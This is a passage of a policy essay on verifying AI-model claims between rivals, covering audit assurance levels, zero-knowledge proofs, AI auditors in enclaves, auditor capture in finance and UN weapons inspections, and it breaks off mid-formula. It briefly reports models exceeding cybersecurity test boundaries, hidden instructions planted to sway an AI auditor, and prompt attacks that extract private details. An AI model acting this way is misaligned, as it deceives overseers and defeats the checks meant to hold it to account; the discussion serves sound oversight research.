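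A model can also behave in surprising ways during a test. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Testers sometimes weaken a model's safeguards on purpose in such tests to measure what it can do. B would have learned from a proof of the resulting score how well the model did, but not that it had gone beyond the test's intended boundaries.

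A model's evaluation score sometimes depends on human judgement. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR had access to the finished model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw written reasoning. It warned that the measurement depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated some of the model's behaviour. A zero-knowledge proof could have certified that the score was calculated correctly under any one set of rules, but someone first had to decide which runs should count.

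### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide outside testing into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from a few weeks of questions to years inside a company. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments start soon.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible (as of January 2026) |
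|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside the main systems, safety cases, samples of logs, staff interviews | Long-running concealment; hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
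| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and the right to examine any decision or document | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that assume the company is trying to deceive | Entirely new tricks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

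At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence and check that the model they tested is the one in use, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. These levels suit a customer or an insurer who worries about carelessness. B would need AAL-4 because it worries about cheating. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and suggest it for checking cooperation between the United States and China.

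AAL-4 requires several independently chosen audit teams with full access to the organisation. They inspect buildings without warning, interview staff, and offer rewards to anyone who reports undeclared computing. They also take chips apart to look for tampering, and specialists attack the verification equipment to find its weaknesses. The estimate of several million dollars a year looks low, since the 20 specialists in the earlier example alone would cost more.

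AAL-4 also requires hardware attestation and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. So the kind of audit a rival state would need depends on much the same technology that might otherwise replace auditors, and it shares that technology's unsolved problems, such as forged attestation reports.

### How far practice has come

When Brundage's non-profit institute, AVERI, launched in January, Fortune (2026) noted that the lowest level resembled the outside testing AI companies already used. METR's evaluation in June was broadly of this kind. METR used remote access to the model and written answers from OpenAI, whose legal and communications staff had to approve the report.

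In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes an open letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set out conditions for such arrangements. In November, OpenAI selected four organisations to carry out embedded assessments. One of them, Apollo Research, was to send six evaluators for four months to study whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers.

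This could have come close to AAL-2, but by early December the two sides disagreed about its scope. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, the dispute shows why auditors want a written agreement, before an audit starts, that they can widen it.

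Governments are also pushing for audits. The Transparency Coalition, a US advocacy group, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that three states have laid the legal groundwork for them. In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit.

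Brundage and colleagues projected in January that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. The argument over Apollo's access suggests that companies are adopting it more slowly. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko adds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Why a judgement does not fit into a proof

If B needs an expert's judgement of A's model, a zero-knowledge proof cannot in general provide it. Such a proof would have to convince B that an expert would approve of the model and reveal nothing else, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that there is no general method for doing this.

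They call the outside judgement an oracle, meaning any source of answers that the prover and verifier cannot write down as a program. In one of their examples, a company wants to convince a partner, without revealing the structure of its secret drug molecule, that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests. The laboratory is the oracle, and both companies can send molecules to it.

Their proof uses a table with a row for each candidate molecule and a column for each test. A 0 means that the candidate passes. With *m* tests there are 2*ᵐ* candidates, so three tests give eight rows:

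| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **101** | 0 | 1 (altered to 0) | 1 (altered to 0) |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The prover claims that some candidate passes every test, meaning that its row of test results contains only zeros, but keeps the candidate's identity secret. In the mathematical model, every entry is a random bit, so nobody can tell which candidates pass without asking the laboratory. With 100 tests there are about 10³⁰ rows, far too many to search. The chance that no row is all zeros is roughly 37%.

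Suppose a protocol convinces the verifier of true claims, exposes false ones and keeps the candidate secret. Without the alterations, no candidate in the table above passes, so the claim is false. A cheating prover picks a candidate at random, say 101, and runs the honest prover's program. Whenever the program queries the laboratory, the cheating prover supplies the altered results, in which 101 passes everything.

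The prover sends the same messages in two situations. In the first, the altered table is the real one, so the claim is true and the verifier should accept. In the second, the original table is the real one, and the verifier should reject. The tables differ only in row 101, so a verifier that never asks the laboratory about that row sees the same evidence both times and must make the same decision, which is wrong in one of the two situations. To decide correctly, it has to ask about row 101, and it can do that only if it knows the secret.

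Giving the verifier more time does not help, and neither does weakening secrecy so that the verifier may learn a good deal about the candidate but cannot recover all of it. The result also covers debate, a proposed method for overseeing AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If only the side defending the claim knows the secret, a verifier could run the opponent's program itself. A debate that kept the secret would then give a single-prover protocol that also kept it, which Chiesa and colleagues have ruled out.

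The theorem shows only that some claims of this type have no zero-knowledge proof, so a particular claim may still have one. It also depends on the results being independent and random. Human judgements are more regular, and an expert who finds one set of attack instructions dangerous will probably find a close copy dangerous too. If A and B can write the expert's rule as a program, they can prove the result in the ordinary way. But they are most likely to want an expert when nobody knows how to write the rule down.

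### A judge who signs

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around their result. The judge digitally signs each question together with its answer. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the verifier no longer has to ask the judge the question.

In the drug example, the laboratory tests candidate 101 and signs a statement for each of the three tests the candidate passes. The company then proves in zero knowledge that it holds valid statements for all three tests and that they concern the same candidate. The partner checks the proof with the laboratory's public key without learning which candidate passed. The construction works for every computation that consults an oracle, and its only cryptographic assumption is a secure hash function.

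For claim 2, an expert could read records of the filed model attempting cyberattacks and sign a verdict on each. A would then show B only a proof that the records came from the filed model, that they covered every agreed task, and that the expert had signed "no serious threat" for every record.

However, the expert is a trusted intermediary who sees everything that A submits. B has to trust the expert to sign only honest verdicts and to guard the signing key. The proof prevents A from misreporting the verdicts or leaving out an unfavourable one, but it can't correct a verdict that is wrong or was bought. A and B could reduce the risk by requiring signatures from, say, four out of five experts, some of them chosen by B.

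The mathematical model also treats the judge as a function that always gives the same answer to the same question, but people are less consistent. A could resubmit the same record and keep only the better verdict, unless the expert numbered the requests or refused repeats.

A and B must still fix the procedure in advance, including any rules that make later questions depend on earlier answers. Signatures therefore let a proof include an auditor's judgement, but an auditor who spots something strange in a record can answer only the question on the form and isn't free to investigate further.

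### An AI model as the auditor

An AI model can investigate unexpected findings, and the parties using it can limit what it reveals far more strictly than they could with a person. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that rivals use a model as their trusted third party. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions, what it may read and what it may output. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database, and can output only "YES" or "NO".

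The model must remember nothing between jobs. As a thought experiment, the researchers, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, imagine building it as a special chip. The users would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, keep it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase its memory. The researchers accept that this replaces one trusted third party with another, but argue that the trust is of a different kind, because the parties rely on the model's ability and the limits placed around it rather than on someone's honesty.

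They also say that these guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography. In their experiment, a 2024 model had to check whether the colours in a small network followed a simple rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. This is weak evidence about today's models, but a short ordinary program could do the same check perfectly, so B would do better with a proof for such precise questions.

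*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype for answering a less precise question, whether secret software does what its owner says. The prover first hashes every file so that it cannot change them during the audit. An AI auditor, designed to run in an enclave, can then list, search and read the files. A second AI system, working for the verifier, asks the auditor questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The auditor may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

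Each answer is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits of information, and a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. At that rate, extracting a two-terabyte model would take about 200 billion sessions. But 80 bits could still reveal a lot about how A trained the model, because many valuable secrets are answers to short questions, such as whether a certain method worked. A would therefore need to see the questions before the session or limit their subject.

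Rowstron tested the system on the public code behind 21 computer science papers, and each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. Two of the questions were whether the code did what the paper described and whether it had produced the published results. With the correct papers, five of the 42 answers were unexpectedly negative or mixed, and these seemed right when a person checked them. When Rowstron deliberately gave the verifier the wrong papers, all 42 answers were "no". In a separate audit of the project's own code, the system found that a draft of the paper described a limit on questions, but the limit had not been programmed yet. A proof would have caught this mismatch only if somebody had already suspected it.

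The system was less consistent on matters of opinion. Three questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was of production quality, so their answers should not have depended on which paper the verifier had, but 18 of 63 answers changed. Rowstron puts the share below 20%, but that is true only if the other two questions are counted too. Nobody checked every verdict by hand. The enclave was only simulated, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, so A would have had to trust Google with its secrets.

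The prover can also try to manipulate the auditor by hiding instructions in the files, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron relies on deterrence and does not claim to prevent this. Both sides sign a record of everything the auditor read, so a hidden instruction leaves permanent evidence. The full record is encrypted with the prover's key. Deterrence may still be enough for companies, because a court can order them to open their files. But no court could force A to do so, and B could read the record only if A agreed.

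For claim 2, the danger could also come from the model under test. If the AI auditor reads the model's output, that output could include text addressed to the auditor to get the model passed.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran a related system on real enclave hardware, an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100. The system lets a model answer questions about a private document in ordinary sentences, which is more useful than answering "true" or "false" but riskier. Without further protection, questions designed to extract protected details succeeded between 49% and 100% of the time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions, and had a second model check each answer and a third rewrite any that revealed protected details. Average leakage fell to 5% or less in every test.

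If attempts were independent, a 5% success rate would still give B a better-than-even chance of extracting a detail within 14 tries. The researchers may also have undercounted indirect leaks, because they used the same type of model, Qwen3-8B, to catch leaks and to count the ones that got through, and it may have missed the same leaks both times. They left out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, and present their results as measurements rather than guarantees.

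Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time, but the protection lowered the models' accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning questions by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. On a task that required finding what several private lists had in common, one model's score dropped from 0.78 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. These were small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights. A model that can judge a frontier developer's safety case would have to be far more capable, and its mistakes might be harder for people to spot.

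A and B would also have to agree on which model to use. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the parties can fully check an enclave's contents only if the model is public, but that a public model is easier to fool with prepared inputs. For example, A could run its own copy of the auditor and revise its documents until they passed. B could make this harder by keeping its questions secret until the audit began. Human experts could also recheck a random sample of the verdicts if A let them see the evidence.

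## Can auditors stay independent of the companies they audit?

An AI developer that needs an outside expert to judge its safety case will normally choose and pay that expert itself, which gives the expert a reason to please the developer. This can lead to capture, in which an auditor comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. Capture can happen without a bribe or even a false statement.

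### Three failures in finance

In 2000 the US energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Enron was hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. Its chief accounting officer and many of its other employees had once worked for Andersen. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it as a client. A month later, after Enron complained, they stopped Carl Bass, an Andersen expert who had objected to Enron's accounting, from advising on the account. Enron went bankrupt that December. An inquiry for Enron's board, led by the law dean William Powers, concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities.

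Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that packaged home loans into securities chose which agencies would rate them, and an agency often earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of those securities were later downgraded.

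Bad forecasting explains some of this, since few people expected house prices to fall so far. But *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found signs of the same bias in the 1970s. Early in that decade, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds while its rival S&P still charged investors, and S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to Moody's level.

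The prospect of a job at an audited company can threaten an auditor's independence as much as fees can. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before leaving, they inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies.

At Wirecard, a German payments company, the problem was who controlled the evidence. Ernst & Young (EY) audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts every year up to 2018. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in trustee accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. According to the Financial Times, EY went three years without asking a Singapore bank directly about the balance there, and relied on documents from Wirecard and the trustee. Germany's audit regulator fined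 EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients. EY has described the case as an elaborate fraud. Wirecard is weaker evidence of capture than Enron, because an auditor that did not fear losing the client could have made the same mistake.

### Changing who pays: an experiment in Gujarat

We can't tell from these cases how the same auditors would have behaved under different terms. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, provides much better evidence on this question.

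Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside environmental auditors. The rules included safeguards that reformers often propose. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

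Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
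- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so choosing better firms does not fully explain the improvement.

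About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. Truthful audits would probably have reduced pollution less if nobody had acted on them.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher pay and still accept side payments. Rechecks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because plants would keep hiring firms known for leniency. The researchers also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

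### Reform in the United States

The Enron and WorldCom scandals led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It gave a committee of independent directors the job of choosing the auditor, and required the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief had worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to enforce these rules. The board inspects audit firms and can fine them.

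The audited company still pays the auditor, however. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, had called for companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. The European Union later required it, generally after ten years. But a new auditor knows the company less well. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that in Italy, which has required companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

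The evidence for inspections is better. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the US. Some governments, including China's, had refused to admit inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to report serious problems, such as doubts about whether a client would survive. The board gained access to firms in China in 2022, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

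In the board's own figures, the four largest firms appear to have improved greatly. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, in 26% of the audits they checked at these firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, so inspectors were still finding faults.

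George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer for the board for 12 years, doubts that the largest firms improved so quickly. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he estimates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14–17%, and puts the odds of such a large drop by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell furthest, from 28% to 5%, and its report is dated two months after the first two. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication, and Kramer suspects that some persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, though he admits that this is speculation. The board might instead have selected easier audits, and outsiders can't compare the drafts with the published reports because the law keeps the drafts secret.

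His suspicion rests partly on what has happened to the board since 2025. The House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC's chairman pushed out the board's head, Erica Williams, in July 2025, and the SEC later appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, to lead it (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). The SEC's chief accountant also came from EY. The leadership change was the board's third overhaul in less than ten years (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*).

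In 2025, the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before Williams left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research. Its budget fell 9.4% to $362.1 million in 2026. *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026) called the cut a first step in refocusing the board on its core mission. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In September, it announced that it would drop a requirement for an external check on audit firms' quality controls, also subject to the SEC's approval (PCAOB, 2026).

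Other changes suggest the opposite. PCAOB's *All Oversight Updates* (2026) lists five new specialised enforcement units, announced in November. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC to Staff New Enforcement Group* reports that the SEC is hiring for its own group to pursue auditors. Whether or not Kramer is right about the reports, the people who oversee auditors can also come under pressure.

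### Why AI auditors are more exposed

Enron supplied well under 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen. An AI evaluator could depend far more on each client, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. It might have five clients and lose a fifth of its income if one left.

An evaluator could also lose its access. A financial auditor has a legal right to see the books, while most AI evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. An evaluator that publishes something embarrassing therefore has reason to worry about getting the next model early enough to test it. Neither OpenAI's right to approve METR's June report nor its dispute with Apollo Research proves that an evaluator softened its findings.

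Many of the people who can test AI models used to work for the companies that make them. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, according to The Decoder, before founding the auditing institute AVERI, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. Former staff may own shares that would lose value after a damaging report. OpenAI also had departing employees agree not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares, until it dropped these terms in 2024 after they became public. Banning everyone with such ties would exclude much of the available expertise, so it is more practical to require evaluators to sell their shares and to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor.

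Secrecy agreements can even hide who funded a test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from revealing this earlier, even to many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now states that most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google.

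AVERI accepts credits for using AI developers' models but takes no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Fortune reported that by its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a target of $13 million, which would pay 14 staff for two years. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI products and would probably gain if audits became common. AVERI is a think tank that promotes auditing, so its funding rule does not solve the harder problem of who should pay for audits.

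Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for more demanding audits. At the lowest assurance level, auditors only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At the second, they must also have several sources of income and observe waiting periods between jobs. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company must pay them, and an oversight body receives the full reports and can inspect their work.

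Existing laws are much less demanding. California's frontier AI act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one. New York City's law on automated hiring tools defines independence more precisely. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a job with or financial stake in the employer or the vendor. However, the company can still choose and pay the auditor.

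AI developers could instead pay into a common fund and be assigned evaluators at random, as in Gujarat. Rechecking would be easier than it was there, because a second team could run the same tests on the same weights, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day. But 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat's first year, and if only three evaluators could do the hardest AI tests, each developer would soon deal with all three and could try to win them over. Paying evaluators for accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare their findings with. When they judge whether a safety case is convincing, rewarding them for agreeing with a second opinion could teach them to repeat what most of their colleagues think.

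### Reputation and liability

In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the US judge Frank Easterbrook argued that an auditor has little to gain from covering up a client's fraud. The auditor's reputation is its greatest asset, and a couple of years' fees could not make up for losing it.

Scandals do hurt auditors. Andersen collapsed within a year of Enron's bankruptcy, though this was partly due to a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examined a KPMG scandal in Germany, where the law largely protected auditors from shareholders' lawsuits. The share prices of KPMG's other clients fell by about 3%, and more of them than usual changed auditors.

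The threat did not protect Enron's investors, however. Andersen as a whole had little to gain from keeping Enron happy, but the partner in charge had built his career on the account. Auditors are also punished only if somebody discovers the error. In Gujarat before the experiment, hardly anyone checked, and auditors won business by being known for leniency.

Liability can come late as well. In 2015, seven years after the crash, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion over its pre-crisis ratings. An AI evaluator with a budget of a few million dollars could not pay for a major accident, and State B could hardly count on State A's courts to punish State A's auditors. Insurers may be more useful, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents also wants the auditor to find the problems. The Decoder notes that insurers and business customers could push developers into audits without a legal mandate.

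### What a proof would take out of the auditor's hands

If a developer proves a test score in zero knowledge, no auditor can change the score to keep the developer as a client or to get a job there. The verifier can check the proof without relying on the developer's goodwill.

Digital signatures could have made Wirecard's fraud harder. If its banks had signed statements of its account balances, EY could have checked the signatures with public keys obtained directly from the banks, no matter who delivered the statements. A corrupt bank employee with access to the signing key could still have certified a false balance.

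Enron's auditors had to judge whether its partnerships were really separate, and a proof that the accounts added up would not have settled that. The rating agencies could have proved that they had run their models correctly, even if the models assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country. For an AI company, someone must similarly judge which tests to use and what score is low enough. If the developer pays the experts who write the predicate, it can get a favourable result before anyone computes a proof. The engineers who review the circuit and the inspectors who vouch for the machines need protection from the same pressure.

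A cryptographic commitment could at least expose some of that pressure. An evaluator could file a hash of its draft report with a regulator before showing the draft to the developer. If the final version differed, the regulator could demand the draft, check it against the hash and ask the evaluator to explain each change. The PCAOB could do the same with its draft inspection reports, but someone with the legal power to see the drafts would still have to request them.

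## Can international inspectors avoid espionage and political pressure?

An international inspectorate would depend on governments to fund it and lend it experts. It would not need fees from AI companies, so it would avoid the commercial pressures on private auditors, but some governments would want to know more than inspectors are allowed to tell them. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, had this problem.

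### How UNSCOM came to rely on spies

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM on 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*, UN inspectors destroyed more of these weapons than the US-led coalition had during the war. But Iraq hid what it could, moved material out of buildings before inspectors arrived and had troops fire warning shots.

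UNSCOM had no intelligence section, so in 1992 it asked governments for help. TIME reported in January 1999 that the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane and supplied satellite photographs, and that Russia sent a senior KGB officer. Jacobs (1999), who served as a chief inspector, describes in *UNSCOM* how intelligence officers joined the teams. UNSCOM told governments which skills a mission needed, and the governments chose the people. Some of those chosen preferred not to name their usual employer, and Jacobs never insisted. Many of the skills needed, such as interpreting aerial photographs, were hard to find outside intelligence services.

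In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan and revealed how Iraq concealed its weapons. The security units that hid them also guarded Saddam, so anyone who monitored their radios to find weapons would also learn about his protection. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, obtained radio scanners from Israel, and UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and sent the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding.

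The United States took over the operation in March 1998 and installed automatic devices that relayed the signals to its National Security Agency (NSA). According to a Washington Post article that Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, only Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, and his deputy could see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones, and UNSCOM could not tell what was missing.

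### What officials admitted

US officials confirmed the radio operation in January 1999, after previously denying that they had used intelligence gathered in connection with UNSCOM for American purposes. They said they had passed on everything relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest, which they described as a by-product of little value. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts press reports, based on sources in the UN Secretary-General's office, that the information had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

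In March 1999, the Washington Post reported a separate operation unrelated to UNSCOM's task. UNSCOM had installed a system in 1996 to send pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises the allegation that the American technicians who installed it hid antennas in the equipment and intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Butler, Ekeus and Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied knowing about this.

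According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House would not comment directly, but its spokesman said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. The report relied on unnamed officials, so the hidden antennas are less certain than the radio operation, which the government admitted. Ritter also claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, but he did not provide proof of all his claims.

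Iraq, which had long accused UNSCOM of spying, banned its inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October. The inspectors left in December, just before the American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

### A successor on the UN payroll

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war, attributes the change to allegations that UNSCOM had been biased and that Western agencies had used it to spy.

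Governments had chosen and paid most of UNSCOM's staff. Under the United Nations (2000) organisational plan, UNMOVIC would employ most of its staff directly and recruit them from as many countries as possible. The UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. Experts on a government's payroll could take part only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval. According to Hansard (2002), a British minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not even have to inform the government which Britons it hired.

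Hans Blix, who chaired UNMOVIC after running the IAEA for 16 years, said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that governments could give his inspectors intelligence but would get none in return. One specialist would receive all of it, and Blix would dismiss anyone who was also working for another agency. He admitted, however, that inspectors might have to tell intelligence services what they were interested in, and this can reveal what they have found.

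UNMOVIC still depended on American satellite pictures under the new rules. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, taking much of its experience with them. Iraq let the new inspectors in only in November 2002, under threat of invasion, so they had less than four months to work. They found no evidence of active weapons programmes, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

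### The IAEA in Iran

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations to the agency. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Their targets included nuclear sites that the agency had been inspecting. Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged sites since. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

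In June 2026 the agency reported that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" and did not know where Iran's enriched uranium was. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), the stockpile includes 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. Between February and mid-November 2026 they inspected only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

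Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while President Trump is threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Its ambassador argued that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The IAEA says Iran is legally obliged to give access, and it has offered to return at short notice and suggested starting with gradual, technical steps. A state that expects to be bombed has reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a weapon, so the refusal alone doesn't show what Iran intends.

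On 5 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi in an interview of passing information to Iran's enemies. Anadolu Ajansı's summary of the interview, *İran*, mentions no evidence for this. But Iran's enemies can learn a lot without anyone breaking the rules, because the IAEA sends its confidential reports on Iran to its member states, which include the United States and Israel. Associated Press journalists have also repeatedly seen these reports.

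### Why access can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that many agreements fail because the access that would prove compliance also exposes things an enemy could use. In their model, one state can arm secretly and another can monitor it. Call them A and B, as before. In each period A can spend *k* on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, B detects the attempt with probability *τ*. If it succeeds, B finds out anyway. Leaving out a discount for future gains, A will keep the agreement if

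[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

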